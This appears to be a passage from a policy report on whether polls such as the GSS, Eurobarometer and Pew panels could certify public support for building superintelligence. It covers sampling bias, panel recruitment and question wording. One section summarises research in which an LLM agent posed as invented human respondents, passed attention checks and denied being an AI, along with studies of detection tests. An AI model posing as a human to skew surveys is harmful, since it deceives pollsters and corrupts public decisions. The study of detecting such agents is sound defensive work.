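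The Standard Eurobarometer is the main series for following trends. It runs twice a year, with about 1,000 face-to-face interviews in most member states. The spring 2026 wave, number 105, also covered the United Kingdom and nine countries that hope to join the EU (Eurobarometer, 2026).

Special Eurobarometers examine one subject in depth for a Commission department or another EU institution, usually in the same interviews as a Standard Eurobarometer wave. The digital policy surveys discussed below are Special Eurobarometers.

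Flash Eurobarometers are for quick answers. re3data, a registry of research data collections, describes them as telephone surveys that any Commission department can request, but some now take place online. CADE's *Eurobarometer shows strong EU concern over children's online safety* (2026) describes one example, Flash 584, which covered children's safety online, democracy, defence and energy. The European Commission published the results 19 days after fieldwork ended and announced them in *Flash Eurobarometer* (2026).

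| Survey round | Completed interviews | How people answered | Fieldwork | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSS 2024, main sample | 3,309 | Face to face, online or by phone | April to December 2024 | By June 2025 |
| GSS 2024, follow-up | 1,065 | Online | August to October 2025 | In a later release of the 2024 data |
| Standard Eurobarometer 105 | 26,415 in the EU | Face to face | 12 March to 5 April 2026 | Before 9 May 2026 |
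| Flash Eurobarometer 584 | 25,904 | Online | 19 to 24 June 2026 | 13 July 2026 |

The Flash survey reached nearly 26,000 people online in six days, which is much easier with a list of people who have already agreed to take surveys. Before using such a survey, a certifier would have to find out how the respondents were recruited.

The Eurobarometer seems to have no equivalent of the GSS's open call for proposals. Getting a question in requires persuading an EU institution to ask it. The Jacques Delors Institute (2012), a think tank that supports European integration, calls the Commission the "driving force" of public opinion analysis in the EU. According to the European Commission's *The Digital Decade* (2024), the Commission's digital technology department requests the annual survey on digital policy, and its communication department co-ordinates the work. The digital technology department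 also houses the AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on the most capable AI models.

### What Europeans have been asked about AI

Earlier Eurobarometer questions on AI were often about jobs. *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), a Special Eurobarometer, covers what people think of robots and AI at work, their effect on employment and the rules that should govern them.

The Digital Decade survey of February and March 2026 came closer to the subject of superintelligence. The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026) reports that 80 per cent of respondents across the EU agreed that AI development should be "carefully regulated to ensure safety", even if developers faced "some constraints". Another 15 per cent agreed that it should go ahead with "as few restrictions as possible", even if that brought "some safety risks". The two figures add up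 to 95 per cent across the EU and 98 per cent in Belgium, so respondents probably had to choose between the statements.

Both statements assume that AI development will continue. Someone who wanted to prohibit superintelligence would have to choose careful regulation, as would someone who looked forward to it but wanted it inspected first, so the 80 per cent could contain any mixture of the two. The question also does not mention how capable the AI would be, who would decide that it was safe, or whether the public should have a say.

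The two statements also describe unequal downsides. Careful regulation imposes "some constraints" on AI developers, who are few among the respondents, while light regulation brings "some safety risks", which could affect anyone. If the downside of careful regulation had been a delay to new medical treatments, fewer people would probably have chosen the first statement. The result is decent evidence that Europeans want AI regulated, but it could not support a certificate in either direction.

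The European Commission's *Children's protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans* (2026) gives changes since 2024 for some concerns about online platforms but no earlier figure for AI regulation, so there is no trend yet. The Commission published these numbers before the full results, which it promised for June. The early release also gives 39 per cent for concern about privacy as a barrier to using AI, while The Brussels Times later gave 37. The difference may be innocent if, for example, the percentages have different bases. But a certification protocol would need to specify which release counted, and preferably stop the Commission from publishing selected figures first.

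### The dispute over bias

The most serious criticism of the Eurobarometer is that the Commission uses it to produce support for European integration. Höpner and Jurczyk (2015) make this criticism in *How the Eurobarometer Blurs the Line between Research and Propaganda*, which reviews surveys from 1995 to 2010. They found questions that were hard to understand, hypothetical, or about things respondents could not be expected to know. Some questions were leading, offered unbalanced options, or followed questions likely to influence the answer. They also allege that the Commission dropped questions that had drawn critical answers in earlier waves. They think it highly unlikely that all this was accidental.

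The complaint predates their review and has continued since. In an earlier version in German, Höpner and Jurczyk (2012) cite the pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, who in 1993 criticised the Eurobarometer's "sunshine questions", which could reveal only the positive side of public opinion. Brussels Signal's *Eurobarometer surveys biased towards pro-EU elite stances* (2023) covers a report for MCC Brussels in which Bill Durodié accuses the surveys of favouring the concerns of EU officials. MCC Brussels is a think tank critical of EU integration, so it has a stake in the argument too.

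Defenders reply that the Eurobarometer uses scientific survey methods and supplies much of the data for academic research on European integration. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the numbers are invented, but a properly drawn sample can still be asked a slanted question. In its disclaimer in the 2024 Digital Decade summary, the Commission says that the interpretations in the document belong to its authors and do not represent the Commission's point of view, but it does not say who chose the questions.

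Openness is a better defence of Eurobarometer. Like Eurobarometer reports generally, *The Digital Decade 2025* (2025) includes the questionnaire and technical specifications, and critics can criticise the wording only because the Commission publishes it. The surveys also report bad news. In the spring 2026 wave, 36 per cent of people expected the European economy to get worse over the next year, 15 per cent expected it to improve, and only 51 per cent said they trusted the EU. The Commission's press release left these results out of its headline, which was about the great majority who see benefits in EU membership.

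The evidence from Höpner and Jurczyk also stops in 2010, and a review of current questions might find fewer faults. Even so, they identified a real weakness, because nothing in the arrangement prevents a department from asking only questions that are likely to get the answers it wants. It is less clear which way the Commission would lean on superintelligence, since it enforces the EU's AI rules but also wants a stronger European AI industry. The direction of the bias might change with the next Commission, so a certifier could not correct for it.

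Some of the alleged faults would be hard for anyone to avoid. A question about superintelligence is hypothetical until someone builds it, and most respondents will know little about the subject. Dropping a question after an awkward result is easier to prevent, because the law that set up the certification could require the Commission to keep asking it.

### How much do response rates matter?

People who distrust the EU may be more likely to turn away an interviewer working for the Commission. If so, the Eurobarometer would overstate support for the EU even with fair questions.

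A survey with a low response rate can still be accurate, though. The error from non-response is (1 − *r*) multiplied by the difference in support between the people who answer and those who do not, where *r* is the response rate. If support is the same in both groups, this error is zero, however few people answer. If support for superintelligence were 5 points higher among those who answer, a response rate of 20 per cent would inflate the result by 4 points, and the GSS's 44.6 per cent would inflate it by about 2.8. Weighting by characteristics such as age and education can reduce the error, but only as far as those characteristics explain the difference.

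For a simple random sample as large as the Eurobarometer's 26,415 people, two standard errors come to 0.6 points. A 4-point error from non-response would be several times larger than this sampling error, which is the one pollsters usually publish. Nobody knows whether people who refuse surveys are more hostile to superintelligence than people who accept them, but it seems plausible for an official survey, since people who distrust governments may well distrust AI companies too. A certifier could investigate by making a much greater effort to reach a small random group of refusers and comparing their answers with everyone else's.

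### Which would suit a certifier better?

The GSS is the better choice if credibility matters most. Its board is at arm's length from the government and the AI companies, its response rate is unusually high, and NORC avoids rewording questions it has asked before. The Eurobarometer's Standard series has a comparable record of continuity, but the Commission can decide what to ask in each wave.

The Eurobarometer could produce results much faster than the GSS. If scientists agreed in January 2029 that superintelligence could be built safely, the GSS would already have finished its 2028 interviews. On the usual schedule, results from its next round would arrive in mid-2031. A Standard Eurobarometer could report by May 2029, and a Flash survey sooner if the question were ready.

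If superintelligence is prohibited until the public agrees to it, though, a slow survey would tend to prolong the ban. The delay would harm people waiting for the benefits of superintelligence, and the harm could be large if those benefits included cures for common diseases. But a late GSS would not lead anyone to build it without consent. A slow survey is more dangerous after a certifier has declared that the threshold has been met. Support could then collapse, for example after an accident, and the GSS might not record the change for two years or more. Commercial and university polls might track support in the meantime.

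Both programmes could be made more independent. The Commission could keep its usual contractors for the interviews but have an outside board of academics write the superintelligence question and publish the results, much as the GSS does. That would probably be the cheapest way to get a credible European figure. Congress could fund the GSS for ten years at a time. Either reform would be easier to agree on before anybody knew which side the results would favour.

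### Coverage beyond the United States and the European Union

Together, the two programmes leave out most of humanity. The GSS gives a national figure for the United States. The Eurobarometer can give separate figures for EU member states, though most of these figures rest on only about 1,000 interviews each. Neither programme covers China, whose agreement would be essential to the treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed.

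The International Social Survey Programme would be the simplest extension of the GSS. Its members come from 43 countries and have included China, and the American part already runs inside the GSS. Unfortunately, it repeats each subject infrequently. It surveyed national identity in 1995, 2003 and 2013, then combined it with citizenship for 2024. On that schedule, a superintelligence question would be asked about once a decade.

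The European Social Survey might be a better choice than the Eurobarometer for a certifier who cared most about independence. Academics run it, participating governments pay for it, and it has surveyed random samples about every two years since 2002. It covers some countries outside the EU, such as Norway and Switzerland. But it shares the GSS's slow timetable.

Gallup's World Poll has the widest reach. It has run since 2005 and typically covers more than 140 countries a year, with around 1,000 adults surveyed in most of them, and clients can pay to add questions. It is probably the only existing survey that could put the same question about superintelligence to most of the world at about the same time. But people do not answer equally honestly everywhere, because those who live under an authoritarian government may hesitate to tell a stranger that they oppose something their leaders want.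 In China, foreign organisations also need official permission to conduct surveys.

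## Can independent tracking polls fill the gaps?

A new question on the General Social Survey takes more than two years to produce a result. Independent pollsters are much quicker and could follow opinion between the rounds of a slower survey. For example, AP-NORC published its September 2026 poll on AI ten days after the last interview. Independent pollsters also choose their own questions, so no government department can drop one that has drawn awkward answers.

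Existing tracking polls do not fill the gaps, because the questions they repeat are about AI in general. A pollster would have to add a question about superintelligence, and the value of the answers would depend heavily on how it recruited respondents.

### What the trackers ask

Pew has asked Americans six times since November 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The surveys were seven to 13 months apart. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the latest results, from 3,488 adults in June 2026. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned, 9 per cent more excited and 37 per cent equally both.

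Nearly all the change in the "more concerned" share happened in less than eight months. It rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent by early August 2023, and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since. A survey that ran every two years could have recorded the rise but not how quickly it happened.

The national figure has held steady, but age groups have moved in opposite directions. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, the share of adults under 30 who are concerned rose from 39 per cent in 2024 to 55 per cent in 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 56 to 47 per cent.

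Pew has made some changes to its method. The 2021 question began with a short definition of AI programs, which later waves left out, and since mid-2024 some panel members have answered by phone instead of online. Neither change explains the jump in 2023, which came between two online waves with the same wording. But if a result were one point above a threshold, a certifier would not want to have to argue that a change in method hadn't caused it.

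Gallup asks about AI in an annual survey with Bentley University. The 2026 wave questioned 3,270 adults in May. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that 9 per cent gave the positive answer, the same share as in Pew's survey.

YouGov repeats some AI questions at irregular intervals, usually with 1,000 to 2,000 members of its opt-in panel. Its 2026 results on AI risks are about AI as a whole. In 2023 it came closer to the subject of superintelligence by asking three times about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list updated until January 2024.

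The British government has tracked public attitudes to data and AI with a roughly annual survey since 2021. The survey mainly covers how organisations use people's data, and the government is not an independent sponsor because it hopes AI will bring economic growth.

The Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS) comes closest to measuring opinion on superintelligence. *Public opinion on AI safety* summarises its 2021 and 2023 waves and reports that Americans came to expect more harm from AI over that period. In a 2023 supplement, 63 per cent supported a ban on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans. That question would be worth repeating, though the survey did not define the term and the result is now three years old.

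An even older question might make a better baseline. In 2018, GovAI, an AI governance research centre, asked Americans about developing machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. According to AI Impacts, 31 per cent supported this and 27 per cent opposed it. A much smaller share, 16 per cent, were "bought in" to superhuman AI in 2025, but that question described a more powerful technology and mentioned extreme risks. A pollster could measure how much opinion has changed by asking the 2018 question again in the same words.

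There is less polling to build on outside the United States and Europe. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 37 countries that found pessimism about jobs and economic inequality. Pew could evidently ask a question about superintelligence in much of the world.

### How people get into a panel

Most of these pollsters draw on a panel, a standing pool of people who have agreed to take surveys. NORC builds its AmeriSpeak panel, which AP-NORC uses, from a random sample of American home addresses. It writes to the chosen households and sends interviewers to some of those that do not reply. For each survey, NORC invites a random selection of panel members, who can answer online or by phone. Pew and Gallup also recruit their panels at random, mostly by post.

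Some people drop out at each stage, and those who remain may differ from those who leave. Some households never open the letter, some members lose interest, and many ignore a particular invitation. For a vaccine survey described in *The Relationship between US Adults’ Misconceptions about COVID-19 Vaccines and Vaccination Preferences*, NORC invited 4,526 panel members and 1,027 completed it. That 22.7 per cent completion rate covers only the last stage. Rates that count every stage are far lower, such as the 3.5 per cent for the AmeriSpeak members added to the 2024 General Social Survey.

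Random recruitment is still very useful because the pollster decides whom to invite, so nobody can join the panel just because they care about the subject.

An opt-in panel, by contrast, is open to anyone who sees the company's advertisements on websites and apps. Members create an account, fill in a profile and take surveys for small payments. When a client orders a poll, the company sends it to members with suitable profiles until enough young men, older women and so on have answered. If people who take surveys for money have different attitudes from people of the same age and education who do not, weighting the answers afterwards cannot remove that difference.

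Some members also lie about who they are. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found people trading tips on getting into paid surveys and buying and selling worker accounts. Many of the supposed bots turned out to be people in other countries who spoke little English.

Careless or dishonest answers can badly distort a result. In one opt-in poll that Roser cites, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked its own panel the same question, 3 per cent agreed. If half the public supported superintelligence and a tenth of an opt-in sample clicked "support" without reading, the poll would show 55 per cent support.

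Probability panels also vary in quality, which outsiders can find hard to judge. The National Science Foundation gave NORC $99,261 for a workshop on panel quality. According to the award abstract, *Workshop on Establishing Standards and Metrics for Probability Survey Panels*, it is not always clear how companies create these panels or how reliable the results are. A certifier could use any standards the workshop produces, though NORC runs a panel itself and so has an interest in what those standards require.

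### Why a huge sample can be worse than a small one

Pollsters can rarely check their results against the truth, but they could for COVID-19 vaccination because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, compared three online surveys with the CDC's count of adults who had received a first dose between January and May 2021.

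| Survey | Responses | How it reached people | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | About 250,000 a week | Invitations to active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 every two weeks | Texts and emails to randomly selected households | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | About 1,000 a week | Panel recruited by post from random addresses | 4 points |

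The smallest survey was by far the most accurate. Its 95 per cent confidence interval contained the CDC's figure in 10 of its 11 waves. In April the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a simple random sample of fewer than ten people would have been.

A large sample does not correct the bias that arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. Suppose that 60 per cent of a population is vaccinated, and that vaccinated people are twice as likely to take the survey. Then about 75 per cent of respondents will be vaccinated, whether 1,000 people answer or 250,000, although the larger survey will have a smaller margin of error.

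Bradley and colleagues traced some of the error to specific design choices. The Facebook survey did not weight its results by education or race, and it underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 points. The Census Bureau could contact only the roughly 81 per cent of households for which it had an email address or phone number. It weighted by education and race, but its estimate was still more than ten points off in late May. Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had none at home, but they made up only about 1 per cent of respondents, so most of its advantage must have come from other factors.

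The big surveys exaggerated the rise in vaccination as well as the level, although people who run trackers often say the trend will be right even if the level is wrong. The errors were only a few points in January and grew as the campaign went on. A superintelligence tracker could have the same problem if enthusiasts became more eager to answer as the technology improved.

The problem also occurred outside the United States. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys in India. The one with about 25,000 responses had an average error of 37 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for the one with about 2,700. Surveys with modest samples can be inaccurate too. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* covers 34 German surveys, of which 29 differed significantly from the official vaccination rate among people aged 18 to 59. The typical error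 was almost ten points.

Nobody keeps an official count of people who support superintelligence, so a 17-point error could go unnoticed for years. A certifier could partly guard against this by adding a few questions to the same survey for which the true population figures are known, such as whether people voted at the last election or hold a passport. A sample whose answers are far from those figures should not count. If the answers are close, the AI result might still be wrong, but there would be less reason to suspect it. Even an error of 4 points, like that of the Axios–Ipsos survey, could put a result on the wrong side of a threshold.

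### When AI answers the survey

AI agents might also answer surveys about AI. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, describes an agent he built to answer survey questions as an invented person. For each survey, he gave it an age, sex, income, education and home state, along with a memory of its earlier answers. It could imitate human reading speeds, mouse movements and typing mistakes. It ran mainly on o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, with about 500 words of instructions and no guidance on individual questions.

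Pollsters use attention checks, such as an instruction to select a particular answer, to catch bots and people who are not reading. Westwood's agent took 20 of these checks 300 times each and passed 99.8 per cent of the time. It also declined 97.7 per cent of tasks that are easy for AI and hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution. When instructed to type 17 if it was human and the first digits of pi if it was a language model, it typed 17 every time.

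Westwood then calculated how many fake respondents it would take to change the leader in a close poll. In seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential election, with an average of about 1,600 respondents, between 10 and 52 would have been enough. The same arithmetic applies to a certification threshold. If 58 per cent of a sample of 1,000 supported superintelligence, replacing 48 randomly chosen respondents with fake supporters would bring the result to 60 per cent.

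The polling industry replied that passing a test is much easier than getting into a panel. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out that panel companies check identities and devices and watch how each member behaves over many surveys, and that Westwood never tried to keep an agent in such a panel. They also object that he withheld some of his code. One of the five works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey respondents, and another used to advise it, but the argument is sound. Westwood himself says an attacker would have to create accounts and get the pollster to select them. He also produced most of his answers without the part of the program that imitates typing, to save time, so his pass rates are little evidence of whether it could pass checks on how people type.

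Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. The five best tests caught every commercial agent that worked without human help and wrongly flagged only 2.4 per cent of the people. The most effective test measured typing. The researchers then ran the survey on seven online platforms, with 76 to 205 respondents on each. At least one of the five tests flagged 6 per cent of respondents on Prolific, 8.6 per cent on Verasight, 19.6 per cent on Qualtrics and 41 per cent on a service that uses Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

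Some of those who failed were probably people pasting in text or looking up answers, so the true share of AI agents may be lower. Verasight describes a Prolific-funded study that found agents in 11 to 16 per cent of Mechanical Turk responses and in 1 per cent or less elsewhere. Both companies sell survey respondents and have an interest in these findings, but both studies found Mechanical Turk to be the worst platform.

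Zhang and colleagues also found that respondents who failed the tests thought it more acceptable to use AI to fill in surveys. When the researchers removed these respondents, the Mechanical Turk sample no longer differed significantly from the people tested in person. Contamination may therefore push answers about AI in a particular direction, which is a worse problem for a superintelligence poll than random noise.

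One agent did pass every test it attempted, but its designer knew all the tests in advance and refined it until none caught it. It did not attempt the reCAPTCHA check, which scores how human a visitor's behaviour looks. It cost $6.23 per survey, while each survey paid $1, and took almost three times as long as a person. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody would use it to make money from surveys. But a company that wanted a ban lifted wouldn't need to profit from the surveys, and at that price 48 fake supporters would cost about $300. The hard part would be getting them into the panel, but a ban that lasted for years would give an attacker plenty of time to build convincing accounts.

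AI agents that can answer surveys are also getting cheaper to run. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) notes that agents have been rare on most platforms partly because surveys pay so little, and warns that cheap agents anyone can run weaken this protection. Agents in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys meant for people. These refusals offer little protection against an attacker, since Westwood's short instructions were enough to make a model pose as a human.

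Detection works best when attackers do not know the tests, so the certifier should probably state in the public protocol that tests will take place and who will run them, but keep the tests themselves secret until afterwards.

Face-to-face interviews at randomly chosen addresses are the safest method, and phone calls to random numbers are probably nearly as good. If a panel recruits by post but collects answers online, a genuine member could ask an AI assistant to fill in the survey, so Westwood's view that sampling by address is likely to be immune is a little too strong for such panels. But an attacker could not add hundreds of invented members without controlling hundreds of the addresses the pollster chose at random. Opt-in panels are more exposed, and surveys open to anyone who clicks on a link are the most exposed.

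Many people might also reject a certificate based on an online poll, even if every respondent was human. *Who Answered This Survey?* cites a March 2026 Verasight poll in which 80 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that bots were answering surveys used to inform public decisions.

### Asking the same people again

Repeated interviews can also change panel members' answers, an effect known as panel conditioning. A person asked about superintelligence every few months may start reading about it, or may stick to an earlier answer to seem consistent. Members may also learn that certain answers lead to more questions, and avoid giving those answers. After a few years, the panel could know far more about superintelligence than the public it is supposed to represent.

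Pew used the same panel for its AI surveys in February 2026 (5,119 respondents) and June 2026 (3,488 respondents), so some people may well have answered both. Repeat participation probably does little harm with two surveys a year on a familiar subject. It would be riskier with a monthly question about a technology that most people have hardly thought about.

A pollster can measure the effect by asking new and long-standing members the same question in the same week. If their answers differ after weighting, conditioning is a likely cause, although people who stay in a panel for years may have been different from the start. Asking each member about superintelligence no more than once a year would also help. A panel of 12,000 could then supply a fresh 1,000 people every month if everyone replied, but it would need to be several times larger at normal response rates.

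People's answers also vary for no obvious reason. PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23% flip rate* describes a study by Jenke and King, which found that about 23 per cent of respondents give a different answer when asked the same question twice in one survey. Better wording and stricter screening hardly reduced that share.

Such slips cancel out only when opinion is evenly divided. If everyone were equally likely to slip on a yes-or-no question, a flip rate of 23 per cent would mean that about 13 per cent of answers were wrong each time. True support of 70 per cent would then show up as about 65 per cent, because more supporters than opponents would slip. The flip rate for a question about superintelligence could be higher or lower, but random answers would still make a high certification threshold harder to reach.

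### When polling firms disagree

Two good polling firms can get different results from the same public in the same week. They may recruit differently, weight by different characteristics, treat "don't know" differently, or use interviewers instead of a web page. Pollsters call lasting differences between firms' results house effects.

Roser compared five American surveys from 2026, all with probability samples, and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one, though the size of the gap varied widely. Pew found more than five people concerned for every one excited. Quinnipiac, which phones random numbers, found that 55 per cent expected more harm than good and 34 per cent expected the reverse. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37 per cent chose, so much of this difference comes from the answer options rather than the polling firms.

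Pollsters have even reached opposite results on whether more people expect AI to do good or harm. AI Impacts lists a Monmouth poll from January 2023 in which 9 per cent thought AI would do more good than harm and 41 per cent thought the opposite. Three months later Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found 49 per cent expecting more good and 31 per cent more harm. Monmouth phoned 805 people and Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 online. Half of Monmouth's respondents chose neither side, compared with a fifth of Rethink Priorities', so the answer options were probably part of the reason here as well. A campaigner on either side could have quoted one of these polls accurately and still misled people.

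Averaging several firms' results helps when their errors point in different directions, but not when the firms share the same error. For example, if people who dislike AI tend to avoid online surveys, every online pollster will undercount them.

A certifier would do better to choose two firms in advance, both with probability panels, and have them ask the identical question in the same week. If one firm was about to close or lose its contract, its replacement should first run alongside it for several waves. Otherwise, replacing a firm that tends to report low support with one that reports 3 points more could push the result over the threshold even if nobody had changed their mind.

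## How should the question be worded, and what if the word changes meaning?

Two good polling firms that ask the same question in the same week can both get misleading results if the question is slanted or people misunderstand it. Pollsters can measure the effect of wording with a split-ballot experiment, which randomly assigns respondents to different versions of a question. Because the assignment is random, a difference in answers larger than sampling error must come from the wording.

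YouGov tested the wording of a question about AI in April 2023, shortly after the open letter that called for a six-month pause. It split 1,000 adults into three groups. It asked the first group only whether they supported a pause on some kinds of AI development, and 57 per cent did. It told the second group that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, and why, and 61 per cent supported one. The third group was also given the critics' reply, and 60 per cent supported a pause.

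YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect, but its experiment could easily have missed an effect of 4 points. Each group had only about 330 people, so two standard errors on the difference between groups come to about 7.5 points. Reducing that margin to 2 points would take about 4,800 people per version. Few pollsters would pay for that, but a certifier might have to if support were close to the threshold.

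In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, a Rethink Priorities survey run a few days later, Elsey and Moss (2023) asked 2,444 adults about the same pause and found 51 per cent in favour. They mentioned only "some" technology leaders, included the view of others who disagreed, and offered a neutral answer. They think the more neutral wording may explain the lower support, though they also used a different sample.

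### What people read about the technology

The definition of superintelligence is the hardest part of the question to write, because the Statement's "essentially all cognitive tasks" is too abstract for many people to picture. Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey added examples such as designing even better AI and outmanoeuvring human organisations. Examples help, but people would probably answer differently if the examples were medical discoveries than if they were military campaigns.

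It is unclear how much the level of capability matters to people. The same respondents read about expert-level AI, which would only match skilled professionals, and 56 per cent did not support it, while 64 per cent did not support superhuman AI. An eight-point gap is small for such a large difference in capability. Some people may object equally to both, or they may not have distinguished between them. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* found that two definitions of human-level AI produced similar public forecasts of when it would arrive, but each definition went to a separate sample, and the comparison did not cover support for building it.

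Monmouth University's respondents were far more pessimistic about AI than Elsey and Moss's. Elsey and Moss suspect this is partly because Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people imagine something hostile.

The name used in a question can affect answers as much as the definition. Since the 1980s the General Social Survey has asked some people, chosen at random, whether the United States spends too little on "welfare", and others the same question about "assistance to the poor". In the early rounds, about a quarter of those asked about welfare said too little, compared with nearly two-thirds of those asked about assistance to the poor. The terms are not exact synonyms, but few people would expect the difference in meaning to produce a 40-point gap.

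A certifier also has to decide whether the question should say that scientists have found superintelligence to be safe. An experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) suggests how much mentioning safety can matter. People imagined working at a technology company and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience. In the control version, 42 per cent of the public gave supportive answers, compared with 21 per cent in a version without safeguards and 48 per cent in a version with them. With about 250 people in each group, the fall from the control version is far too large to be chance, but the rise could be.

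Although the scenario is far removed from superintelligence, it suggests that if a question leaves out safety, people will answer based on their own assumptions about it. The Statement requires both scientific consensus and public support, so the fairest approach is to wait for the consensus and then report it in the question. Asking earlier, with "if scientists agreed that it was safe", would make people imagine a situation that many might not believe is possible.

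No published split-ballot experiment appears to have tested how naming the companies that would build superintelligence affects answers. A well-known political equivalent is a 1995 Washington Post poll that asked Americans whether to repeal the fictitious Public Affairs Act, telling half of them that President Clinton wanted repeal and the other half that Republicans in Congress did. Democrats and Republicans tended to follow their own side. Bryson Gillette's description named Meta and OpenAI, so some answers may partly reflect what people thought of those firms. A question meant to last for years should avoid company names, because a firm's reputation can fall quickly.

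### What people can answer

The best-known wording experiment compared "allow" with "forbid", which seem to be opposites. In 1940 the pollster Elmo Roper asked some Americans whether the country should allow public speeches against democracy, and 21 per cent said it should. He asked others whether it should forbid them, and 39 per cent said it should not. Refusing to allow something evidently feels milder than forbidding it. If the same effect held for superintelligence, a survey would measure much less support for it by asking whether the government should allow it than by asking whether the government should forbid it.

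Answers also depend on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute found that support for a temporary ban on more powerful AI fell from 63 to 21 per cent when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Its June 2026 poll found a smaller effect for local data centres. Fifty-seven per cent chose to ban them when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, and 38 per cent when they came with safety rules. The description of the ban was identical each time.

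The institute also asked about federal oversight of AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent, partly because the policies themselves differed. The institute reasonably takes this as evidence of a robust majority. But four of the eight results are above two-thirds and four are below, so a certifier with a two-thirds threshold could have reached either verdict by choosing the question.

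Agree-or-disagree statements are a poor choice for certification because some people tend to agree with whatever they read. In the 1970s the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked half a sample whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60 per cent did. About 57 per cent of the other half agreed that social conditions were more to blame. The AI Policy Institute used this format in a poll where 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can demonstrate control. A question that asked people to choose between opposing views would probably have found a smaller majority.

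If a question does not offer "don't know", many people will give an opinion they do not have. In a Cincinnati survey in the late 1970s, about a third of people gave an opinion on the Public Affairs Act, which did not exist. Far fewer did so when interviewers first asked whether they had an opinion. Superintelligence is a real subject, but many people have hardly thought about it.

A survey that offers "don't know" needs a rule for counting the people who choose it. In the poll by Elsey and Moss, 51 per cent supported the pause, 25 per cent opposed it, 20 per cent were neutral and 4 per cent did not know. Leaving out the neutral and "don't know" answers raises support to 67 per cent. The 51 per cent figure suits the public-support condition better, because people who take no side have not given their support.

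### What comes earlier in the questionnaire

Earlier questions can change the answers to later ones. In 1948 NORC asked Americans whether the United States should let in Communist reporters from other countries, and about 37 per cent said yes. When it first asked whether the Soviet Union should let in American reporters, 73 per cent said yes to the question about Communist reporters. Many people who had just said that American reporters should be let in felt obliged to allow the same for Communist ones.

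The evidence on AI is mixed. In early April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 adults how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence, then about the pause, and then about extinction. Critics on social media complained that this order primed people to worry. In a later poll of 1,000, YouGov asked about extinction before asking about the pause, and listed eight other possible causes of human extinction. In both polls, 46 per cent were concerned that AI would end humanity.

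Support for the pause was 69 per cent in the large poll and 61 per cent in the small one among people who got the same wording. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The order may have mattered, or interest may have faded in the days after the open letter. YouGov did not assign the order at random, so its polls cannot show which explanation is right.

What people read before a question can also influence their answers. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues) found that people who read a text presenting AI as social progress supported it more than those who read one presenting it as a Pandora's box. Pictures, including ones of menacing film robots, had no effect by themselves. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that positive messages about AI's effect on the environment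 lowered support for regulating AI.

These effects matter because polls about superintelligence tend to include many other questions about AI. Bryson Gillette asked people to judge the benefits and risks of superhuman AI as reasons for or against developing it. The AI Policy Institute asked about smarter-than-human AI immediately after presenting a statement that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI. Agreement with the two statements was nearly the same, 84 and 82 per cent. A certifying question should come before anything else about AI, which is easy in a short poll but may be hard in a shared survey such as the Eurobarometer.

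### How Britain tests a referendum question

British referendums offer a model for checking a question before anyone knows the result. A post for the LSE explains that the Electoral Commission, which oversees UK elections, has a legal duty to assess whether voters can understand a proposed referendum question. The duty comes from the Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000. The Commission publishes its advice, and Parliament decides whether to follow it.

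The Commission has researchers ask members of the public to read the question and explain what they think it means. Ipsos' *Referendum on Scottish Independence* describes one such test, in which researchers interviewed 203 people in depth and held ten focus groups with another 62 over about four weeks in late 2012. The Scottish Government had proposed to ask, "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" The Commission found that "Do you agree" could lead people towards yes, and the final question did not include the phrase.

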